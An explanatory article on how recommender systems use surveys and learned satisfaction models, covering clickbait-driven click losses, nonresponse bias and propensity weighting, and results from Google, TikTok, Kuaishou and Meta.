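# Training recommender systems on learned satisfaction signals, and how those signals fail

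## Why clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction

A recommender system is software that picks videos, news articles, posts, products or other items for a person from a collection too large to browse. Most large recommenders learn from users' behaviour to predict which items a user will click on, watch or share, and they put the most likely ones at the top. A click shows that someone opened an item, but not whether they were glad they did. One remedy is to train a second model, a satisfaction model, to predict how satisfied a user would be with an item, and to use its predictions when training the recommender.

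### How a recommender chooses

Running a large neural network on every item at every visit would cost too much, so platforms work in stages. The first stage, retrieval, uses a cheap method to cut the collection down to a manageable set of candidates. A ranking model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Finally a formula combines those estimates into one score, and the feed shows the items with the highest scores. In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum:

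score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(share) + …

The social network X is a current example. It published the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the accompanying documentation, X says the feed draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from everywhere else. A single model predicts engagement probabilities for all of them, and each post's final score is a weighted combination of its probabilities.

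Other platforms do much the same. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. It describes the weighted sum as typical, though the full formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Platforms have no settled way to choose the weights. Experiments that compare them must be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations, and estimates from ordinary usage data are distorted by differences between users that are hard to adjust for.

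### The click loss

The ranking model learns its probabilities from past records. Take a headline that reads "Doctors beg people to stop eating this fruit". The article behind it is a short note saying that grapefruit interferes with certain medicines. Each time the platform shows this headline, it records y = 1 if the user clicks and y = 0 if not. If the model had predicted a click with probability p, the click loss for that record is

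L = −[ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. Suppose the model predicts p = 0.2. If the user clicks, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If the user scrolls past, it is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all records, which is lowest when p equals the true click rate. If 30% of similar users click, predicting 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.61, while predicting 0.1 gives 0.76.

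Suppose that out of every 100 people who see the headline, 30 click and only 6 of them are glad they did. A plainer headline, "Grapefruit can interact with some medicines", draws 12 clicks, and 10 of those readers are glad. A ranker that sorts by click probability puts the first headline on top, although it disappoints 24 people and the second disappoints 2. Both click probabilities are already correct, so more data or a larger network would not change the order.

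Clicks can also understate how much people like something. *MTRec* (2025), a paper on inferring satisfaction from behaviour, points out that a user may skip a video because they have already seen something similar on another platform. The paper also explains that simple data cleaning has had limited success because it treats misleading clicks as random noise. These clicks aren't random, because an alluring headline pushes many people's clicks in the same direction.

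### Behaviour, stated satisfaction and benefit

Behaviour, stated satisfaction and long-term benefit are different things. Behaviour includes both engagement and retention. Cunningham and colleagues define *engagement* as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like or some minutes of watching, and *retention* as the user's continuing choice to use the platform, which companies count in daily or monthly active users. Stated satisfaction is how people answer survey questions about a particular item. Long-term benefit is whether someone is better off, in their own considered view or in fact, for having seen the item.

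Clicks, satisfaction and long-term benefit can differ widely, and no system observes long-term benefit directly. In the grapefruit example, a reader clicks the headline, spends four minutes hunting for the name of the fruit, and gives the article two stars out of five. If that reader takes one of the medicines, the article may still have benefited them, but the platform's records wouldn't show it.

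Some behaviour is more informative than a click. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Participants in their workshop also thought that actions which take effort or show intent, such as bookmarking an item or writing a long comment, matter more for retention than quick ones. But a measure of time spent would still count the minutes a reader spends hunting through an article in its favour, and people can keep returning to a platform out of habit rather than satisfaction.

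### Proxies, rewards and reward hacking

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. Clicks, watch time and survey answers are all proxies for benefit. A *reward* is the number a system is trained to maximize. Some recommenders have an explicit reward because they use reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to make choices that bring more reward over time. A ranker trained on the click loss has no reward in the strict sense, but sorting a feed by predicted clicks has much the same effect as giving the system a reward of one point per click.

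*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the reward used in training and what its designers want. A reward of one point per click is misspecified, because the grapefruit headline earns a full point from each of its 24 disappointed readers. Optimising such a reward can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the system raises the reward by exploiting its errors, without the improvement that the designers meant it to measure. A recommender is hacking its reward if it collects more clicks by filling the feed with headlines like the grapefruit one while its readers grow no happier. This can happen without any intent, because ordinary training favours whatever scores well.

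Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The largest effects came from dropping the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to carry advertising. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A company that judged the change on a two-week test would probably have kept it. The experiment didn't measure satisfaction, but it shows that short-run engagement can be a poor guide even to long-run engagement.

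### Evidence that behaviour and satisfaction diverge

The most direct comparison is between what a person did with an item and how the same person rated it. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2021) made this comparison in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, using more than two million interactions on a commercial platform. Each interaction had a survey rating from one to five and a completion ratio, which is the time the user spent on the item divided by its length. The median completion ratio rose with the rating, but completion ratios varied widely within each rating, and ratings varied widely among interactions with similar completion ratios.

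Completion ratio is only one signal, and a model that combines many could do better. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that survey ratings correlate highly with what users do after consuming an item, such as liking or dismissing it, but most users never do either. Only about 2% of users respond to surveys, and those who do may not be typical.

A second kind of evidence comes from asking people about whole feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023, when its algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement. They recruited 806 users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person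 followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets in random order, without being told which set a tweet came from. Among other questions, they answered whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one when they used Twitter ("yes", "indifferent" or "no").

Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. According to the supplement to Milli and colleagues' preprint, users did not want about 13% of the tweets in each list. Among political tweets, they did not want 22% of those the algorithm chose, compared with 16% of those in the chronological list. Readers also saw anger in 62% of the algorithm's political tweets, compared with 52% of those in the chronological list. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without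 it, so higher usage went together with political content that people wanted less.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. People preferred this timeline, but it was built from their own ratings, so the other outcomes are more informative.

| Average per tweet | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference |
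|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0–4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Anger felt by the reader (0–4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Happiness felt by the reader (0–4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Partisanship (0–2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Share hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% |

Ranking by stated preference undid much of the rise in anger and partisanship, and it made readers happier than either of the other lists. The drawback was that nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets from their political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, and the hostile share dropped to 5.4% with no loss in stated preference. There were many ties to break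 because people had answered "yes" to well over half of the tweets.

The audit has limits that matter for designing a ranker. It covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The audit also compares lists, while the Google analysis matches a person's click with the same person's answer. For most of what Twitter showed people, predicted engagement was a tolerable guide to what they said they wanted, and this overall result deserves as much attention as the political one.

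Later work on X suggests the same, using people's general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 users on a standard scale of 19 values and compared their "For You" feeds with their feeds of followed accounts. As Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports, the "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, and people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values used to rank their feeds, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. These results are weaker evidence about satisfaction, since a person may be glad to have read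 a post that conflicts with their values.

### Stated preferences also err

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. They may also give answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. For example, a reader who enjoyed the grapefruit scare story may still say they want fewer stories like it.

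*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes this problem in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard scores as unreliable. The participants blamed the gap on feeds that rank by engagement, but they may equally have overstated their appetite for quality. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people without it. To reduce social desirability bias, the researchers asked participants to build a feed for an imaginary person. Participants rated these feeds as more satisfying and higher in quality than one built to maximise engagement. These ratings are better evidence of what people think a feed should contain than of what they would be glad to have read.

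Behaviour can correct some of these errors. If a user gives five stars to a long report on water policy but stopped reading in the second paragraph, the completion ratio is probably the more accurate measure of satisfaction. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore include both kinds of signal in their reward, and Milli and colleagues propose that platforms give stated preferences more weight while continuing to use engagement data.

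## Asking users whether they are satisfied

The most direct way to find out whether someone was glad to see an item is to ask them. Large platforms show users a one-question survey in the feed and train a satisfaction model on the answers. What the model learns depends on how the question is worded, which items it covers, when it appears and who replies.

### What to ask

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the "uncertain" option means that people without a clear opinion don't have to guess. Google uses a scale of one to five. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues count a three as dissatisfied because user studies suggested that only fours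 and fives express satisfaction.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys that TikTok runs. One asks whether the user liked a video. The other asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" picks a reason, such as that it is sexually suggestive, hateful or spammy. These reasons can show the platform what people object to, which a star rating doesn't.

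Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, compared three questions with each other. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, report on surveys in a video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Each survey contained one question with a five-point scale of answers:

- Interest match: "To what extent does this video match your interests?"
- Worth your time: "Was this video worth your time?"
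- Likelihood to return: how likely the user is to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this".

The researchers then trained a model to predict whether a user would return the next day, counting a return only if the user watched more than a small minimum number of videos. The model's baseline inputs were 28 days of the user's history, the same day's activity, details of the video and the user's reactions to it, and some demographic data. The researchers tested how much adding each survey answer improved its predictions.

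| Survey answer added | Answers collected | Correlation with likelihood to return | Accuracy for next-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Interest match | 58,872 | 0.58 | 78.2% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 0.63 | 78.0% |
| Likelihood to return | 63,708 | – | 83.0% |

Only the question about likelihood to return made a statistically significant difference. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for users with little history on the platform. For these users, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

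Meta ran the three surveys separately, so the researchers averaged each user's answers within a category of content and correlated the averages. The results therefore reflect people's attitudes to a type of video, and answers about a single video may agree less. The correlations also varied by subject. For videos about learning, motivation and DIY, "likelihood to return" correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with "interest match" (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with "interest match" (0.65, against 0.51).

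### Satisfaction or retention?

The question about likelihood to return has an advantage in this test because it asks people to forecast the same behaviour that the model predicts. The result shows that people's forecasts add information that their records don't contain about whether they will return, but not that the question measures satisfaction.

Being satisfied with a post is different from wanting more like it. Someone who takes an affected medicine and reads "Grapefruit can interact with some medicines" may be completely satisfied but not want to see similar posts. Someone who watches prank videos every night may honestly answer "very likely" when asked how likely they are to want more, and still think the evening was wasted. If a platform chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict whether users return, it will prefer the question that scores the prank videos higher.

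The test also doesn't count against "worth your time", because one good video among the hundred that a person watches in a day may not affect whether they open the app tomorrow. A correlation of 0.63 means that the two measures share about 40% of their variation, so likelihood to return carries some information about satisfaction, but most of its variation comes from something else. Bakhshi and colleagues describe likelihood to return as a measure of intention and say that their results, including those from a 14-day ranking experiment, don't establish any longer-run value to users. A team that wants to raise satisfaction should at least keep asking whether videos were worth people's time, so that it notices if the two measures diverge.

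Other checks against behaviour have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues validate Kuaishou's question by showing that users who answer "satisfied" engage more than usual with that video, and users who answer "dissatisfied" engage less. This is reassuring, but platforms run surveys because behaviour is an unreliable guide to satisfaction, and a survey that agreed perfectly with behaviour would add no information. Yu and colleagues report that the share of "like" answers on TikTok correlates strongly with the number of daily active users. They give no figure for the correlation, and a popular new feature could raise both at once.

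Some surveys ask about more than one item. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for research. POPROX regularly asks its users about longer-term effects, such as whether the service helps them explore and understand new topics. To keep the surveys short, the researchers measure each effect with a single question from an established scale. These questions come closer to measuring long-term benefit than a rating of one video can. But an answer about several weeks of news can't be attributed to any particular article, so it is more useful for comparing two versions of a recommender than for training a model to score items.

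### Which items to ask about, and when

Kuaishou shows its question at the bottom of the video player, and only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Li and colleagues explain that this ensures people have seen enough to judge. It also excludes people who leave immediately.

Suppose 100 people see a one-minute video version of the grapefruit scare story. Sixty leave within five seconds, annoyed by the opening. Forty keep watching, and thirty of them are satisfied. Even if everyone surveyed responded, Kuaishou's rule would give a satisfaction rate of 75%, while the rate among all 100 people is 30%.

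Google asks users about an item sampled from their recent engagement history. Asking later gives people time to form a considered view. For example, someone who opened a scare story knows by then that the article was a short note about medicines. But people forget what they read, and the survey leaves out anything they scrolled past without opening.

Meta's three surveys appeared immediately after a video, at random positions in the feed, whether the user had watched the video, reacted to it or skipped it. A small playable version of the video stayed on screen above the question. Of the three designs, this one covers the widest range of what the feed showed people. But an answer about a skipped video records a first impression, and a person can skip a video in two seconds that they would have been glad to finish. An immediate question also misses regret that sets in later.

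None of these surveys covers items that the recommender didn't show. But a ranker chooses among candidates that the user hasn't seen yet, so the satisfaction model has to extrapolate when it scores them.

### How few answers arrive

Surveys interrupt people, so platforms ration them. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the questions they see. The share of views that produce an answer is therefore below

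0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would on average provide less than one answer in 100 days. A video with a million views would collect fewer than 100 answers, and even 100 answers would only establish its satisfaction rate to within about nine percentage points either way. Most videos have far fewer views and will collect no answers at all.

Google's figures are similar. With a response rate of about 2%, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues estimate that there is roughly one answer for every few thousand engagement signals. Platforms therefore need a satisfaction model to predict how satisfied a user was with an item from the few answers they have.

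### Who answers

Having few answers is a bigger problem because the people who give them aren't typical. *Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse et al., 2020) compared response rates on Google's recommender at different levels of satisfaction and found that more satisfied users were more likely to respond. The raw answers would therefore overrepresent satisfied users in a model's training data.

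The size of the error is hard to measure, because people who don't answer leave no rating to compare. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) attempts an estimate in a different field, customer support. Customers of a consumer-goods firm rated only 6% of its 8,880 support conversations in a month. The researchers had a language model estimate customer satisfaction from every transcript on a five-point scale. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for all of them. Some of the gap may come from the model's errors, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with customers' own ratings. The researchers also work for a company that sells this kind of analysis. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with Google's finding.

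### Weighting the answers

The usual correction is *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights each answer by one divided by its propensity, the probability that the answer ends up in the data. If people of a certain kind answer one survey in 100, each of their answers stands for 100 people.

Suppose a platform surveys two groups of 1,000 users.

| | Satisfied in truth | Response rate | Answers | "Satisfied" answers | Weight of each answer |
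|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent answerers | 90% | 4% | 40 | 36 | 25 |
| Rare answerers | 50% | 1% | 10 | 5 | 100 |

Of the 2,000 users, 1,400 are satisfied, or 70%. The unweighted answers give 41 out of 50, or 82%. Weighting them gives 36 × 25 + 5 × 100 = 1,400 satisfied out of 40 × 25 + 10 × 100 = 2,000, which is the correct 70%.

A general formula gives the size of the raw error:

average among those who answer − average among everyone = Cov(p, s) / p̄

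Here p is a user's probability of answering, s is their satisfaction, Cov(p, s) is the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together, and p̄ is the average response rate. In the example, Cov(p, s) / p̄ is 0.003 / 0.025 = 0.12, the 12-point difference between 82% and 70%. A low response rate causes no bias if users' probability of answering is unrelated to their satisfaction. But because p̄ is in the denominator, even a weak relationship can cause a large bias when the response rate is around 2%.

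To train a satisfaction model, the platform applies the same weights to the loss:

L = Σ (1 / pᵢ) · ℓ(sᵢ, ŝᵢ)

The sum runs over the answers, sᵢ is the user's answer, ŝᵢ is the model's prediction and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) proposed this approach for recommenders in general, and pointed out that any method of estimating probabilities can supply the propensities. For surveys, the propensity is the chance that the platform shows the survey multiplied by the chance that the user answers it. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a study with Kuaishou, stresses that both steps affect whose answers are collected and about which items, because the platform sends surveys only to some users about some items, and users then ignore most of them. A platform that shows surveys at random knows the exact chance of showing one and only has to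 estimate the chance that the user answers.

Weighting makes the estimates less stable. In the example, the ten rare answerers carry half of the total weight. If one of them had answered differently, the weighted estimate would have moved by five points and the raw figure by two. Most systems therefore limit the weights. With a maximum weight of 50, the estimate in the example would be 1,150 / 1,500, or about 77%, which is more stable but still too high. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method also depends heavily on accurate propensities, and that setting them well remains a major challenge.

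### Results from Google, TikTok and Meta

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues trained one network to predict both the user's rating and whether the user will respond at all. They used the response predictions to weight the examples for training the rating predictor. Because 98% of surveys go unanswered, they trained the response predictor on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the true response rate. They limited the weights to the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates.

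Weighting reduced the model's errors for users and items with low response rates, and did not increase them elsewhere. The researchers also ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Using the weighted predictions in the ranking reduced unsatisfying experiences overall. These experiences fell most among people who rarely answer surveys, and rose slightly among those who answer most often.

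Yu and colleagues did something similar at TikTok, where one of the most useful predictors of whether someone will answer a survey is how many they have answered before. They measured how often the model ranks a video the user disliked above one the user did not dislike, where 50% is chance. For the quarter of users least likely to answer, weighting raised this figure from 71% to 86%. They also weighted the survey answers in an A/B test, where reports of sexual content fell by 1.44% before weighting and 3.9% after. The weighted figure may be more accurate, but it isn't an independent check because the weights came from the same response model that the researchers had used in training.

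Meta used a variant called the covariate balancing propensity score. An ordinary response model is fitted only to predict who will answer, while this one is also fitted so that, after weighting, the people who answered resemble the wider group in age, region, time on the platform and activity level. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the remaining difference in each characteristic was below a tenth of a standard deviation. In January 2026, Meta described a similar correction on its engineering blog for its interest-match survey on Facebook Reels, but still listed bias in survey sampling and delivery as a problem to work on.

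### What weighting cannot fix

All of these methods assume that among people with the same measured characteristics, those who answer surveys are as satisfied as those who don't. Google's and TikTok's tests can't check this, because they measure errors only on answered surveys. People who rarely answer may be quite different from people who never do.

Suppose that among the rare answerers, satisfied users respond 1.6% of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.4%. The platform still receives ten answers from 1,000 people, so it still estimates a response rate of 1% and gives each answer a weight of 100. But eight of the ten answers are now "satisfied", which raises the weighted estimate to 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%. The true figure is still 70%. The unweighted estimate would be 88%, so weighting removes only a small part of the error, and the platform couldn't detect the rest from its records.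 Balancing the groups by age and activity wouldn't help either if people who answer differ from those who don't in their mood that day.

Statisticians call this nonignorable nonresponse. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) examines it in opinion surveys on subjects such as unemployment and trust in the news. It uses ratings of the interviews as a clue to how reluctant people were to respond, and finds that the correction can shift the distribution of answers in ways the observed answers alone would not have suggested. An in-feed survey has no interviewer, so a platform would need another way to gauge reluctance.

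Weighting also fails when there is no chance of an answer, because there is nothing to weight. This applies to users who dismiss every survey and, at Kuaishou, to every video that a user abandons before the question appears. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may respond at random, and weighting can make this problem worse if a random answer gets a large weight.

Even an A/B test doesn't remove nonresponse bias. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that the two groups are alike at the start, but answering is optional and the change under test can affect who answers. If a new feed version irritates some users so much that they stop responding to surveys, the average rating can rise even though nobody is happier. Comparing the two groups' response rates is an easy first check, but equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people answered.

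A stronger check is to offer a random sample of users payment for answering, so that far more of them respond. If their answers differ from the weighted estimate for everyone else, the weights probably leave some bias uncorrected, although payment may itself change what people say. The POPROX researchers are considering such incentives, mainly to get more answers.

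## Predicting survey answers and using the predictions in ranking

A ranker must score every candidate, but platforms have few survey answers, so they use a satisfaction model to predict the rest. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms do this. YouTube described a neural network for predicting survey answers in 2019, and Facebook has built models that predict whether people would call a post "worth your time" or "inspirational". YouTube's *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys as an input to the system.

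Google put predicted survey answers into the reward that trains one of its recommenders. Meta adds its predictions to the ranking score and also uses them to train the models that retrieve candidates.

### Google's satisfaction head

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues started from a recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, takes in the items the user has consumed so far. Further layers combine its output with context such as the time of day and the type of device. The result is a list of numbers called the user state, u. Each item a also has a list of numbers, its embedding vₐ, which the network learns during training. The policy recommends item a with probability

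π(a | u) = exp(u·vₐ / T) / Σ exp(u·vⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all items in the collection. The product u·vₐ is large when the item suits the user, and the temperature T sets how strongly the policy favours items with the largest products.

The researchers added a second output to this network, the satisfaction head. It takes the same u and vₐ, passes them through a few layers of its own and outputs ŝ, the probability that this user would give this item four or five stars. Survey answers are too rare for a network to learn about every user and item from them alone. The researchers hypothesize that sharing u and vₐ with the policy helps because the head can use representations learned from all the engagement data, but they don't report a comparison with a separate network.

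Sharing could also let a few noisy survey answers distort the representations the policy depends on, because in ordinary training the head's errors adjust every layer that contributed to its prediction. The researchers prevent this with a *stopped gradient*, which lets the head's errors change only the head's own layers. Only the policy's training changes u and vₐ. But the head then has to work with representations built for engagement. If two videos attract the same viewers for the same length of time and only one is misleading, their embeddings may be almost identical, and the head would then give them almost the same score.

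The head learns from binary labels, with four and five stars as "satisfied" and everything else as "dissatisfied". Most answers are "satisfied". If the share were 80%, a head that always predicted "satisfied" would be right 80% of the time but useless for ranking. The researchers therefore multiplied the loss on each dissatisfied answer by a constant. They judged the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen satisfied answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen dissatisfied one, where 50% is chance. Constants of 3 and 5 worked best. Raising the constant too far made both the head and the policy less accurate.

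The extra weight makes the predictions too low, so the researchers recalibrate them afterwards. For a weight of w on dissatisfied answers, the standard correction is

ŝ = w·q / (w·q + 1 − q)

where q is the raw prediction. Suppose 80 out of 100 similar answers are satisfied and w is 4. The 20 dissatisfied answers now count as 80, so the head learns q = 0.5, and the correction gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Recalibration restores the proportion among people who answered the survey, so any nonresponse bias remains.

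The head and the policy train at the same time, but the head's scores are nearly random early in training, so the policy learns from engagement alone at first. The researchers add predicted satisfaction only once the head is working properly.

### Does the model predict the item or the user?

Christakopoulou and colleagues tested which inputs helped the head most. The item's identity predicted survey answers better than the time the user spent on it. Adding the item's creator helped slightly, and adding the time spent as well helped considerably. The head predicted the answers just as well when it was given only the user state and none of these item features, and it did better still with both kinds of input.

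One possible explanation is that some people give higher ratings than others. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate 100 items, and Ana is satisfied with 90% of hers and Ben with 50% of his. A model that predicts 0.9 for everything Ana watches and 0.5 for everything Ben watches has an AUC of 74%, although it has no information about any item. It couldn't improve either person's feed, because it gives all of a user's candidates the same score, which leaves their order unchanged.

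The user state may also carry information about the item. A recommender picks items that resemble what the user has recently watched, so the history gives a good idea of what the survey was about. The overall AUC can't separate these two explanations. A team could calculate AUC separately for each user, but few users give enough answers. The improvement from adding item features to the user state is more relevant for ranking, since only that part of the prediction is certain to depend on the item.

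### From prediction to reward

Google's recommender learns with REINFORCE, a method that goes through past recommendations and raises the probability of each one in proportion to the reward that followed. An older policy made many of those recommendations, so the method also reweights them to reflect what the current policy would choose. Christakopoulou and colleagues define the reward as

reward = engagement × f(ŝ)

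Here engagement is what the user actually did, and f is a function of the head's prediction. The reward applies to items the user has already consumed, so the head can use the time spent on them as an input. In the full system, the engagement term also includes a discounted share of engagement with later items, but the examples below count only the seconds watched on one item.

The simplest choice is f(ŝ) = ŝ. In live tests, this reduced the time people spent on unsatisfying items but produced no statistically significant increase in satisfying engagement. Raising ŝ to a power greater than one helped slightly. The researchers got much better results from a function they call a hinge:

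f(ŝ) = ŝ if ŝ > 0.75, and 0 otherwise

They chose the threshold of 0.75 by comparing the head's predictions with the distribution of survey answers. Without the recalibration described above, the item that satisfied 80 people out of 100 would score 0.5 and get no credit.

Suppose a user watches a ten-minute compilation of food scares and a shorter video explaining how grapefruit interacts with medicines. The table shows how much each view would count at different levels of predicted satisfaction.

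| Video | Seconds watched | Predicted satisfaction | Reward without hinge | Reward with hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 600 | 0.70 | 420 | 0 |
| Explainer | 200 | 0.80 | 160 | 160 |
| Compilation | 600 | 0.76 | 456 | 456 |
| Explainer | 200 | 0.99 | 198 | 198 |

Without the hinge, the compilation at 0.70 gets more than twice the reward of the explainer at 0.80, because it runs three times as long. With the hinge, its reward is zero. This doesn't directly lower the compilation's probability, but that probability falls as training raises those of other videos, because the probabilities add up to one.

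If the head predicts 0.76 instead of 0.70, however, the compilation earns 456 points, more than even an explainer that the user is almost certain to like. Above the threshold, predicted satisfaction can raise the reward by at most a third, from a factor of 0.75 to 1, while time watched can vary tenfold or more. The hinge therefore filters out items below the threshold, but among the rest the policy still mostly favours those that people watch longest. Small errors in the head matter most close to 0.75, where a few hundredths can decide whether a ten-minute view earns any reward.

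The hinge also makes differences between users matter more. If the head predicts about 0.5 for everything Ben watches, all of his viewing scores zero and the policy learns nothing from him. It then learns mostly from users like Ana, for whom almost all predictions are above the threshold. A team that copies this design should check what share of each group's viewing passes the threshold.

### Google's month-long test

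Google tested the reward in an A/B test that ran for more than a month on a fixed, randomly assigned set of users. Several retrieval models supply candidates to the platform's final ranker, and the researchers changed only one of these models. The control group's version was trained on engagement alone, while the treatment group's version was trained on engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction, with the hinge. Both versions kept training throughout the test on data less than a day old.

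| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement (from a learned model) | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement (from a learned model) | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two rows show the main results, both statistically significant. Survey answers were too sparse to serve as the main measure, so the researchers used a second learned model to predict how each user would have rated every item they consumed. They then combined these predictions with measured engagement. They describe this model as independent of the satisfaction head, with very different inputs and architecture. Google couldn't use the second model in the reward because it was too complex to connect and its predictions weren't fresh enough.

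The second model's scores are predictions, although Christakopoulou and colleagues call them "ground truth". Both models estimate survey answers, so if they learned from the same respondents, they could both be wrong about people who never respond. The result shows that the policy did more than exploit quirks of one network, but it could still have exploited an error that both models share.

The researchers also used this metric to choose between versions of the system. A head that predicted the probability of satisfaction did better on it than one that predicted the star rating. The researchers suggest this may be because the metric's model was trained with the same kind of loss. If so, the metric is biased towards satisfaction models that resemble its own. Choosing the best of several versions on one metric also tends to somewhat overstate that version's performance.

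The other rows provide a better check. Likes, dislikes and dismissals all improved significantly, even though the head had not used them as inputs or labels. Real survey answers improved too, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for them, and they come only from people who respond. The changes are small, but the test altered only one source of candidates, and the final ranker could still discard anything from that source. The results are good evidence that the reward reduced the number of recommendations people disliked, but weaker evidence that it increased the number they were glad to see.

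The figures in the final version of the paper, published in 2025, also appear in an earlier version, *Driving User Satisfaction via Reward Shaping in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022). The test is therefore at least four years old, and the baseline recommender is older than many now in use.

### Meta's interest model

Meta built a small satisfaction model on top of its main ranking model, which it left unchanged. According to Meta's engineering blog, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model learns from thousands of daily answers to the interest-match question on Facebook Reels. Its inputs are the main ranking model's predictions of user actions, along with other information about the video and the user's behaviour and interests. It outputs the probability that the video matches the user's interests.

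This design suits sparse data, because a small model with informative inputs needs far fewer answers than a large network. It also offers a way to choose the weights in a ranking formula. If people who are likely to share a video also tend to say it matches their interests, UTIS gives the share prediction more weight. But it has the same weakness as Google's stopped gradient, because much of its information comes from a model trained to predict engagement.

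UTIS replaced rules that inferred a user's interests from the clusters of videos they had engaged with before. Mengxi Lv and colleagues, who built UTIS, explain in an abstract in RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session* (2025) that such rules are prone to a feedback loop. For example, the ranker shows someone more cooking videos, they watch some, and the rules count this as further evidence that they love cooking.

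Meta compared the old rules and the new model against survey answers. *Precision* is the share of videos a method identified as matches that users agreed were matches, and *recall* is the share of true matches that the method found.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 59.5% | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| UTIS | 71.5% | 63.2% | 66.1% |

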